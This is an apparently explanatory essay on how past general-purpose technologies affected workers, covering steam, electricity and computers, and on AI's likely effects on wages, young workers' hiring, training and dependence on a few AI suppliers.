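Hand-loom weavers' pay had more than halved by 1820, when power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth and the number of hand-loom weavers was still rising. These dates suggest that the power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the collapse, was not its only cause. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept entering the trade as pay fell. The power loom then made it impossible for pay to recover.

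Parliament's investigators calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Some weavers also refused to give up working at home and setting their own hours. By the middle of the century, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a hand-loom weaver. Weavers' pay never recovered, and the harm ended only as the trade disappeared, with just 10,000 weavers left by 1860.

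Spinning machines had already taken work from women across rural England, and farm families who had relied on that income ate worse without it. Threshing machines took away farm labourers' winter work, and the labourers rioted between 1830 and 1832. The greatest harm was probably in the American South, which supplied most of Lancashire's cotton. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and planters forced enslaved people to move across the region and work harder to produce it. Several economic histories of the cotton industry leave this harm out, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out, and no series of British wages includes it.

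### How far did reform end the harm?

British workers had little means of demanding help. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the Reform Act of that year mainly gave the vote to the middle class. Many working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867. The law forbade workers to bargain together until 1824, and unions did not gain secure legal standing until 1871. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day, but neither Act helped men who wove at home.

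Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained once industry began to create new tasks, such as running railways and doing the design, repair and clerical work of larger factories, and once workers had the power to claim part of the proceeds. The timing supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Real wages were rising by the 1830s or 1840s, a generation before most wage earners could vote, so the vote cannot have started the rise. Reform probably did more to shorten hours, get young children out of the mills and secure workers a share of later growth.

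### Electricity in American factories

Electric light and power stations existed by the early 1880s, and factories began using electric motors soon afterwards. Yet steam engines still provided about 80 per cent of the power for American factory machinery around 1900, according to Devine (1983). By 1929 electric motors provided 78 per cent.

Productivity growth took just as long to pick up. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that the amount manufacturers produced from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

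Paul David found much of the cause in the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Each machine had to stand where a shaft could reach it, which was often not the best place for the work. To repair or move one part, the owner might have to stop the whole plant.

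At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Many then gave each cluster of machines its own motor, which was called group drive. This saved some power but kept most of the old layout. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight through. The building could be lighter because it no longer held up heavy shafts, and one department could close for alterations while the others kept running.

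Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. A working steam plant was already paid for, and cheaper power alone rarely justified scrapping it. Electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Managers also had to learn how to arrange the new plants, the kind of investment that produces the productivity J-curve. When business boomed in the 1920s and firms built new factories, they could design them around electric motors.

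David and Wright stress that technology explains only part of the faster productivity growth in American factories. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to waste less of their workers' time. British factories also electrified between the wars, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent a year. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which produced workers who could quickly learn new routines.

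There is less evidence about who lost. Factory employment in the United States was about the same in 1929 as in 1919 despite a large rise in output, so people who might once have gone into factories had to find other work, many of them in shops and offices. Those who kept factory jobs were generally better paid, but employers had become choosier, which presumably hurt people with little schooling. Mass unemployment came only with the slump of the 1930s. The United States introduced unemployment insurance and stronger union rights in 1935, mainly in response to the slump rather than to electric motors.

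### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American businesses had been buying computers for over thirty years, yet since 1973 output per hour had grown only about half as fast as in the decades before. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

Paul David argued in *Computer and Dynamo* that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, because electricity had taken forty years to raise productivity in factories. Computers were also still scarcer than they seemed. David and Wright cite estimates that they provided at most 1.5 per cent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, but about 18 per cent by 1992.

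Productivity growth did eventually revive, with output per hour rising by about 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the earlier rate, despite the dot-com crash. This seemed to support David's argument. But the measured gains from computers did not last long. Growth then fell back to about its old rate, whereas the fast growth that began with factory electrification lasted into the 1970s.

Computers also changed which jobs were available. Programmers could write down the steps for keeping accounts, filing records or controlling a machine tool, but not for managing a department or cleaning a hotel room. Much of the routine work was in the middle of the pay scale. The economist David Autor found that sales, office, production, repair and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of American employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Employment grew in highly paid professional work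 and in low-paid services such as care and catering. A bookkeeper who lost her job could rarely become an accountant, so workers like her often moved into lower-paid jobs.

Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages fell significantly for less educated American workers after 1980, and that people who specialised in automated tasks lost both earnings and employment. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) compares these decades with early industrial Britain, since in both periods technology advanced and profits soared while typical wages stagnated. No reform on the scale of Britain's Factory Acts followed in the United States. The evidence that computers took over routine tasks is strong, but how much they contributed to stagnant pay is still disputed, because American workers also faced competition from imports and their unions were shrinking.

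### Is there a common pattern?

All three technologies took decades to produce large economic benefits. Electricity took about forty years from the first factory motors, computers took slightly longer from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, and steam took nearly a century. Steam's harm was concentrated among weavers and their towns, and the computer's among workers in routine jobs. It is harder to identify who lost from electricity. The idea that societies repair their institutions after such harm is based mostly on Britain's experience. America's reforms of 1935 responded to the Great Depression, and the computer has not yet led to similar reforms.

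Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes from this kind of history that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, politics and military power, but gradually and at different times in different places, because many obstacles delay an invention's effects. A feature published by the IMF (2025) likewise concludes from steam, electricity and computing that AI's full economic impact will take time.

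Steam, electricity and computers are too few cases to establish a law, and they are not independent, since computers run on electricity. Historians also chose them because they succeeded. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform the whole economy, but it seldom appears on lists of general-purpose technologies. Anyone who studies only the successes will find that every disappointing early decade led to a boom. We therefore cannot tell from these cases whether AI's weak effect on productivity so far is the start of the same pattern. David and Wright gave a similar warning about computers, whose spread matched that of electric motors almost exactly for a while. They thought the match might be a coincidence and refused to predict a boom from it.

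The same bias affects the reassuring view. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, observes that gloomy predictions about great technologies have rarely come true. That is a fair summary for whole countries over a century or more, but the predictions did come true for the weavers. Trajtenberg also expects AI to eliminate many occupations.

### What if machines can do most of the work?

Earlier machines left people many tasks that no machine could do. When spinning moved into factories, there was still weaving to do, and as hand weaving declined, there were railways to run and accounts to keep. By Crafts's figures, the lower middle class, which included many of these new occupations, grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. AI might take over existing tasks and also many of the new ones that arise. The economist David Ricardo recognised the underlying problem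 in 1821, when he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do everything workers did. Two years earlier, he had told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

Garfinkel separately considers the possibility that AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields. He argues that the closest precedents would then be the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Both changed how nearly everyone lived, much more than any single machine did. These two cases are an even weaker basis for prediction than the three cases of steam, electricity and computers.

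The range of tasks left for workers matters because the recovery of British wages depended on it. In Robert Allen's account, wages caught up because owners kept adding machines, and machines needed workers. One weaver could mind two power looms, so a mill that went from 100 looms to 200 needed 100 weavers instead of 50. If looms needed no workers, adding more would raise output without raising the demand for labour, and the process that ended Engels' pause would not operate. People might still earn a living from work that customers want a human to do, or from owning some of the machines.

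Demand for labour can fall sharply when new machines take over the tasks that earlier ones left, as happened with horses. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the demand for them, because goods still had to be carried to and from the station. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over that work as well, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and retrain, so the comparison is useful for understanding the demand for labour but not for predicting how a society would respond.

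Several lessons apply no matter how much work AI leaves for people. Pay can collapse while employment is still rising, as it did for the weavers, so anyone watching only job counts may notice the harm late. A booming occupation is not necessarily safe, because high pay makes it more profitable to develop a replacement. National averages can look tolerable while a single trade or region is ruined. The lesson about delay applies only partly, since AI may do some of the reorganising itself.

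If AI can do most kinds of work, we can no longer expect wages to catch up eventually. We also cannot assume that reform will follow the damage as it did in Britain, where employers still needed the workers who demanded it. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that if machines replaced human labour instead of assisting it, people would have little bargaining power and their incomes would depend on the decisions of those who controlled the technology. Protections might therefore have to come before the jobs disappear, rather than decades later, as they did for British workers after the power loom.

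## What happens to workers when AI takes over tasks?

A machine that takes over part of a job may leave the worker better or worse off, depending on how many tasks still need a person, how much cheaper the product becomes and whether new kinds of work appear. As of late 2026, there is no sign that AI has caused general job losses. But the occupations most exposed to AI have become harder to enter, especially for young people.

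### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A paralegal, for instance, searches case law, drafts letters and reassures clients. If software takes over the search, it displaces labour from that task. It also makes legal services cheaper, so clients buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere. Either way, demand rises for the tasks that people still do. New tasks, such as checking the software's citations, may also appear and bring some labour back.

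How far a lower price protects jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI halves the time a translator needs for each page, and the price halves too. If customers then order 40 per cent more pages, the trade needs only 70 per cent as many translators as before, but if they order four times as many, it needs twice as many translators.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, workers in the United States gained roughly as many new tasks as they lost to automation, but that over the next thirty years they gained only about half as many as they lost. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates. The paper is from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models.

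### When wages fall although output rises

Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If each worker produces $100,000 a year and labour receives 60 per cent, average pay is $60,000. If automation then raises output per worker by 5 per cent but cuts the labour share to 55 per cent, average pay falls to $57,750. With that lower share, output per worker would have to rise by more than 9 per cent for average pay to increase.

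Wages are most likely to fall when a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces. If a company replaces a receptionist who earns $40,000 a year with a phone system that costs $38,000 a year, workers lose $40,000 in wages and the economy gains only $2,000. If the system costs $4,000, somebody has $36,000 more to spend, and much of that will pay for other people's work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that replace workers but save little "so-so" technologies. A mediocre AI that employers adopt widely could therefore hurt workers more than an excellent one.

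The supply of capital also matters. Korinek and colleagues show that workers and owners of capital share any gain in productivity roughly as follows, when labour starts with 60 per cent of income:

0.6 × (rise in wages) + 0.4 × (rise in the rental price of capital) ≈ gain in productivity

If productivity rises by 3 per cent and the rental price of machines stays the same, wages rise by 5 per cent. But if the rental price rises by 10 per cent because firms all want chips and data centres at once, wages fall by about 1.7 per cent despite the same productivity gain. In the long run firms can build more machines, which lowers the rental price and lets wages catch up, as in Robert Allen's account of Engels' pause.

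### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

In 2024 Acemoglu used the task model to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He started from a finding that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, measured by their value. Another study suggested that automating about 23 per cent of such tasks would pay within a decade, which left 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early trials suggested savings of about 27 per cent of labour costs. Since labour was only a little over half of the total cost, the overall saving was 14.4 per cent. The gain in productivity was therefore

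4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

The method is still standard, but the inputs have changed. The 20 per cent figure came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before they could work as agents for hours at a time. Korinek and colleagues now treat it as the low end of a range that runs to about 50 per cent. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Later field trials and data from leading firms imply savings of about 26 to 36 per cent on each task, close to Acemoglu's figure or somewhat above it. An estimate based on conversations with Claude is that AI saves about 80 per cent of the time a task takes, but this leaves out much of what slows work down in a real office.

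Workers still use AI for only a small share of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of American work and that people used it about a tenth of the time when it could help, so AI was used in about 1.4 per cent of all work. By Acemoglu's method, that would have raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent in total, too little to stand out in national statistics. AI can therefore produce large gains in trials while barely raising productivity across the economy.

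### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues calculated how three sets of inputs would affect the American economy by the start of 2030. They divide workers into those in "cognitive" occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who make up 62 per cent of employment, and everyone else. In their model, AI directly affects only the first group.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
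|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
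| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by 0.7 per cent, close to Acemoglu's estimate, but by 2030 instead of over ten years. In the extreme scenario, the gain is about twenty times as large. GDP is a third higher than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Owners of capital receive the whole increase, and some workers may lose political influence along with their income.

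The average wage rises in all three scenarios, but that result depends on how quickly firms can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1 per cent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, although GDP would be 21 per cent higher.

How quickly employers cut pay determines whether cognitive workers lose wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, almost 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If their wages could fall freely, only 2.6 per cent would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If their wages hardly moved, 24 per cent would be unemployed. Workers could therefore be much worse off even if unemployment stayed low.

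Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and they leave out several things that could make the outcome worse. In their model, lower spending by unemployed people does not weaken the economy, and a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. But growth could also be larger than the model predicts, because it assumes that discoveries do not improve AI and so research speeds up only slightly. The scenarios start from the same point and hardly diverge before 2028, so the 2026 statistics, which show little disruption, are compatible with all three.

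### If AI could do every task

All three scenarios leave people with plenty of work that AI cannot do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied what happens if that work runs out. In their 2024 model, machines take over tasks from easiest to hardest while firms keep adding capital. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move into, wages can keep rising. If there is a hardest task that humans can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages may start to fall before then if automation moves faster than firms can build machines for the remaining workers to use.

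In a 2025 paper, Restrepo reached a less dramatic conclusion about wages. If computers can do all valuable work, nobody will pay an accountant more than it costs to have computers do the same work. That cost may be high, because chips used for accounting cannot do something more profitable at the same time. So wages need not fall to nothing, and people may keep some work that growth does not depend on. But growth comes from adding computers, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In both models, people without capital depend on whatever their labour is still worth or on what others give them.

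### Why speed matters

AI adds to ordinary unemployment by the share of workers it displaces each year multiplied by the average number of years they take to find a new job. If it displaces 1 per cent of workers a year and each takes six months to find a job, 0.5 per cent are out of work because of AI at any time. If the displacement rate and the search time both triple, to 3 per cent a year and eighteen months, that share rises ninefold to 4.5 per cent.

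Job searches are likely to lengthen as displacement speeds up, because more people compete for each vacancy and growing occupations may not yet have created enough jobs. Changing occupation is also hard in normal times. Korinek and colleagues calculate from American survey data for 2010–19 that only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive occupations. Among managers and professionals the figure was 10 per cent. In a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026, the typical respondent expected someone displaced by AI to need about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with about three months for a normal search.

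If change is slow enough, employers can reduce their staff without dismissing anybody. In the Anthropic Institute's model, about 7 per cent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal year, so employers who want 5 per cent fewer staff can leave some posts empty. This hurts the people they would otherwise have hired, many of whom are young.

### Why the losses from Chinese imports lasted

Workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition can struggle badly to find others, though economists once expected them to do so fairly soon, if necessary by moving. This happened during the "China shock", the surge in Chinese exports after 1990. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American local labour markets according to how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. The most exposed places lost more factory jobs and had lower wages, higher unemployment and more people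 on disability benefits. Government benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income.

The growth of Chinese imports levelled off around 2010, but in the places hit hardest the share of adults in work was still lower in 2019. Few of the affected workers moved away. A laid-off furniture worker often had family nearby and a house that had lost value, and local shops were cutting staff too because their customers had less to spend. Autor and several co-authors later found that the number of jobs in these places did eventually recover, but that the people who had lost their jobs recovered much less. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care and retail, and went largely to immigrants or to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed.

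Job losses from AI may be spread more evenly across regions than those from import competition, since almost every city has office workers, whereas furniture factories cluster in a few towns. That would spare many places a spiral of falling local spending. But factory workers displaced by imports could look for work in sectors that imports did not affect. If AI affects most office occupations at once, a displaced bookkeeper may find that similar occupations are shrinking too.

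### The gap among young American workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment in each with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched.

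Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment between 2022 and 2026 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, up from a 15 per cent shortfall a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. A chart published by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows that among customer service representatives, employment of older workers held steady or grew while that of the youngest fell.

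The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations fell at least as much for young people in exposed jobs as for those in other jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares. Among the hand-loom weavers, by contrast, pay fell before employment did.

How people use AI also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the model. Young people's employment fell in the first group but did not fall consistently in the second. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in the second group. This pattern fits the task model well and is harder to explain by a general slump in office work.

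### Is AI the cause?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the diagnosis of AI damage is flawed and propose interest rates as an alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records since 2018.

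| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. This comparison is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries.

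Education is a much stronger alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so a fall in demand for graduates could itself be an effect of AI. If something else hurt graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is closer to the truth.

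Remote work is also hard to rule out as an explanation for the apparent effect of AI on beginners. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they will rarely meet, and jobs that people can do from home tend to be exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of this effect. They used online profiles and job advertisements, with seniority levels assigned by the data firm Revelio Labs, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and workers' ages. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, the effect of AI persisted in their own data.

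The evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment in exposed occupations has two main weaknesses. First, these occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline merely reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young people's relative employment in these jobs has fallen by 30 points since 2020, of which 13 points returned it to its earlier level and 17 came after November 2022. Second, and more worryingly, the decline is much smaller in other data. A large government survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms, which also use AI most.

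Most of this research is also limited by how it measures AI's reach. Several prominent studies compare jobs by their exposure to AI or by records of its use, according to a Brookings review. Bick and colleagues found that exposure is a rough guide to who uses AI, and some of the jobs counted as exposed may hardly have changed. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American occupations, but it could account for half or less of the estimated 19 per cent by which they have fallen behind.

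### Evidence from other countries

In a study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) similarly found that since late 2022, firms in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations where AI can do or assist more of the work. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that it concerned people aged 21 to 29 and that the decline amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year.

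Fewer permanent contracts ended as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Some of the fall in hiring may therefore reflect a market in which workers stay in their jobs and few posts become vacant. Remote work also complicates the French figures. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), which covers the 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs, points out that the jobs most suited to remote work are also the easiest to automate.

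In the Statistics Canada paper *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. But they could not separate AI's influence from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid changes in population and trade tensions with the United States.

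But total employment can grow while newcomers struggle. Bank of Canada researchers also found no broad change in the labour market, yet job seekers seemed to have more trouble getting into exposed occupations than in 2019. The gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed people widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reports. The two groups lost or left jobs at nearly the same rate. An Irish government report also found that firms had adjusted mainly through hiring, according to Gizmodo.

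Similar results across countries make a purely American cause, such as a change in US tax law, less likely, but they do not rule out shared causes such as the pandemic, higher interest rates and the spread of remote work. Companies' explanations are of limited help because blaming AI for a hiring freeze may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales.

There is less evidence of productivity gains. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed an early-2026 Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms. About two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those users said it had already made them more productive. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate fall in employment. For the United States, Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition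 is still to come.

### Who will train the experienced workers?

Firms that hire fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced people to choose from later. In many professions, beginners do routine work in exchange for training. A junior lawyer, for example, learns which clauses cause trouble by checking hundreds of contracts. Drawing on theoretical work by Enrique Ide and by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making senior staff more productive.

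Suppose a junior costs a firm $70,000 a year in pay and supervision and does routine work worth $70,000, so training her costs the firm nothing. If AI then does half of that work at almost no cost, the firm loses $35,000 a year on her, or $105,000 over three years of training. Once trained, she will earn her employer $150,000 more than it pays her, so she is still worth hiring if she is sure to stay. But if there is an even chance that a rival will recruit her as soon as she is trained, the firm can expect to recover only $75,000, and it does better to recruit experienced people from its competitors instead of hiring juniors.

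Every firm has the same reason to stop training, and after some years there are too few experienced people to recruit. The industry would have gained $45,000 from each junior it trained. A single firm that resumed training would bear the full cost and lose half its trainees to rivals, so this is a structural risk in the sense used earlier. Juniors could accept much lower pay in return for training, as apprentices once did, but few people can live on half a salary for three years.

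This shortage is still a prediction. The payroll data show fewer juniors, which is the first step, but a shortage of workers with ten years' experience would not appear until the 2030s. Rising pay for experienced staff would eventually give firms a reason to train juniors again, though new trainees would take years to fill the gap. AI may also shorten training. When a software company gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, the newest agents improved most, and they kept some of the improvement during outages.

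AI might also become able to do senior work before the shortage arrives. Employers would then have little reason to regret not hiring juniors, but the people they turned away would have neither the experience nor the senior jobs that required it. The risk to employers is greatest if AI can replace beginners long before it can replace the people who check its work.

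## What happens when everyone depends on a few AI suppliers?

A firm that hands its staff's work to AI comes to depend on the AI's supplier. If most of an economy relies on the same few suppliers, those suppliers can raise prices, and a single fault can stop many organisations at once. In late 2026, competition among suppliers of AI models was strong, but far fewer companies supplied the chips and data centres that run the models.

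### Why supply may concentrate

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers must recover $10 from each, while a company with one million must recover $1,000. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google trained the seven models with the highest computation estimates. About half of all notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest, so other companies may belong on that list.

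Chips are also scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of these companies also invest in the AI developers that rent their computers.

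Companies that already sell software to businesses have an easy way to sell them AI. Microsoft offers its Copilot assistant inside Word and Excel, and Google has built its Gemini models into Gmail and Docs, so an office can start using either without approving a new supplier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out models through their clouds, where many customers already keep their data. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts their shares of the cloud market at 26, 19 and 16 per cent, or 61 per cent together. Their joint share was also 61 per cent in 2023, and it was 63 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Anthropic and SpaceX entered the market's top ten for the first time in 2026.

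A firm that has built its work around one AI model must pay to switch to another. Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 a year on a model and a rival charges 20 per cent less. Switching would save $40,000 a year, but if it costs $150,000 to rewrite the instructions, reconnect the records and recheck the results, the insurer would need almost four years to break even. Its current supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than competitors do without losing the insurer's business.

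Three companies received most of what businesses spent on AI models in 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent.

Chip-making has the fewest suppliers of all. Nvidia's designs provide about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2025 that TSMC makes the processors of Nvidia and AMD as well as those that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for themselves, so companies with competing designs depend on the same manufacturer. Other firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, but Epoch AI reports that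 Nvidia's share of the supply rose from about 45 per cent in early 2024 to over 75 per cent by late 2025, leaving less for its competitors.

### Ten hospitals, one supplier

In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model or supplier and so tend to fail together. Suppose ten hospitals use AI to run their emergency departments. Each has its own supplier and a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that closes the department for a day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals instead share one supplier with the same 1 per cent risk, all ten close together about once a century. The expected number of closures is 0.1 a year in both cases.

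Ten hospitals closing at once can do far more harm than ten closing at different times, because ambulances can drive past one closed hospital to the next. Suppose ten hospitals rely on AI suppliers that each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that closes every hospital they serve. If one closure does 1 unit of harm and ten simultaneous closures do 100, the expected harm is about 0.1 units a year with separate suppliers and 1 unit with a shared one. To be as safe as the separate suppliers, the shared supplier would need a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. A large company may manage that, since it can afford better engineers and more backup equipment, so sharing a supplier is sometimes the right choice.

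The hospitals have little reason to find out whether they share a supplier. Each faces a 1 per cent risk either way, and one that paid extra for an unusual supplier would mostly be protecting other hospitals' patients. Experience is also misleading, because a shared supplier looks safer. No hospital closes in 99 years out of 100, whereas with separate suppliers some hospital closes in about one year in ten. Monoculture is a structural risk because it arises from choices that are sensible for each hospital.

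### Shared judgement in hiring

Widespread reliance on the same AI system can do harm even when the system is working. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms may each gain by replacing their own recruiters with the same, more accurate screening program, yet hire worse people overall than if they had all kept their recruiters.

In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. If the first firm hires someone else, the second firm's recruiter, judging independently, prefers her to the other remaining applicant 70 per cent of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent.

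Now a vendor offers a program that ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. If both firms use it, they take the top two names on the same list and miss her whenever she comes last, so the chance that either hires her is only 85 per cent. Yet each firm does better with the program:

| One firm's chance of hiring her | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the program |
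|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 50.5% | 42.5% |

When both firms adopt the program, each has a 42.5 per cent chance instead of 44. A good enough program would avoid this loss. One that ranked her last only 10 per cent of the time would do better than the two recruiters even when both firms used it.

If ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant one time in five, and their errors are independent, all ten will reject her about once in ten million cases. If they all use the same program with that error rate, her chance of being rejected by all ten is one in five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a fuller model by Peng and Garg, in which a shared evaluator helps applicants identify suitable matches but makes outcomes much more variable for those at high risk. It also cites research on equally accurate models that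 give conflicting predictions about the same person. Employers with a reason to use different models could therefore often do so without losing accuracy.

### Do different models make the same errors?

Buying AI from different companies protects against shared mistakes only if their models fail in different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models' errors were highly correlated even when the models came from different developers, so competition to build better models may not produce more varied ones.

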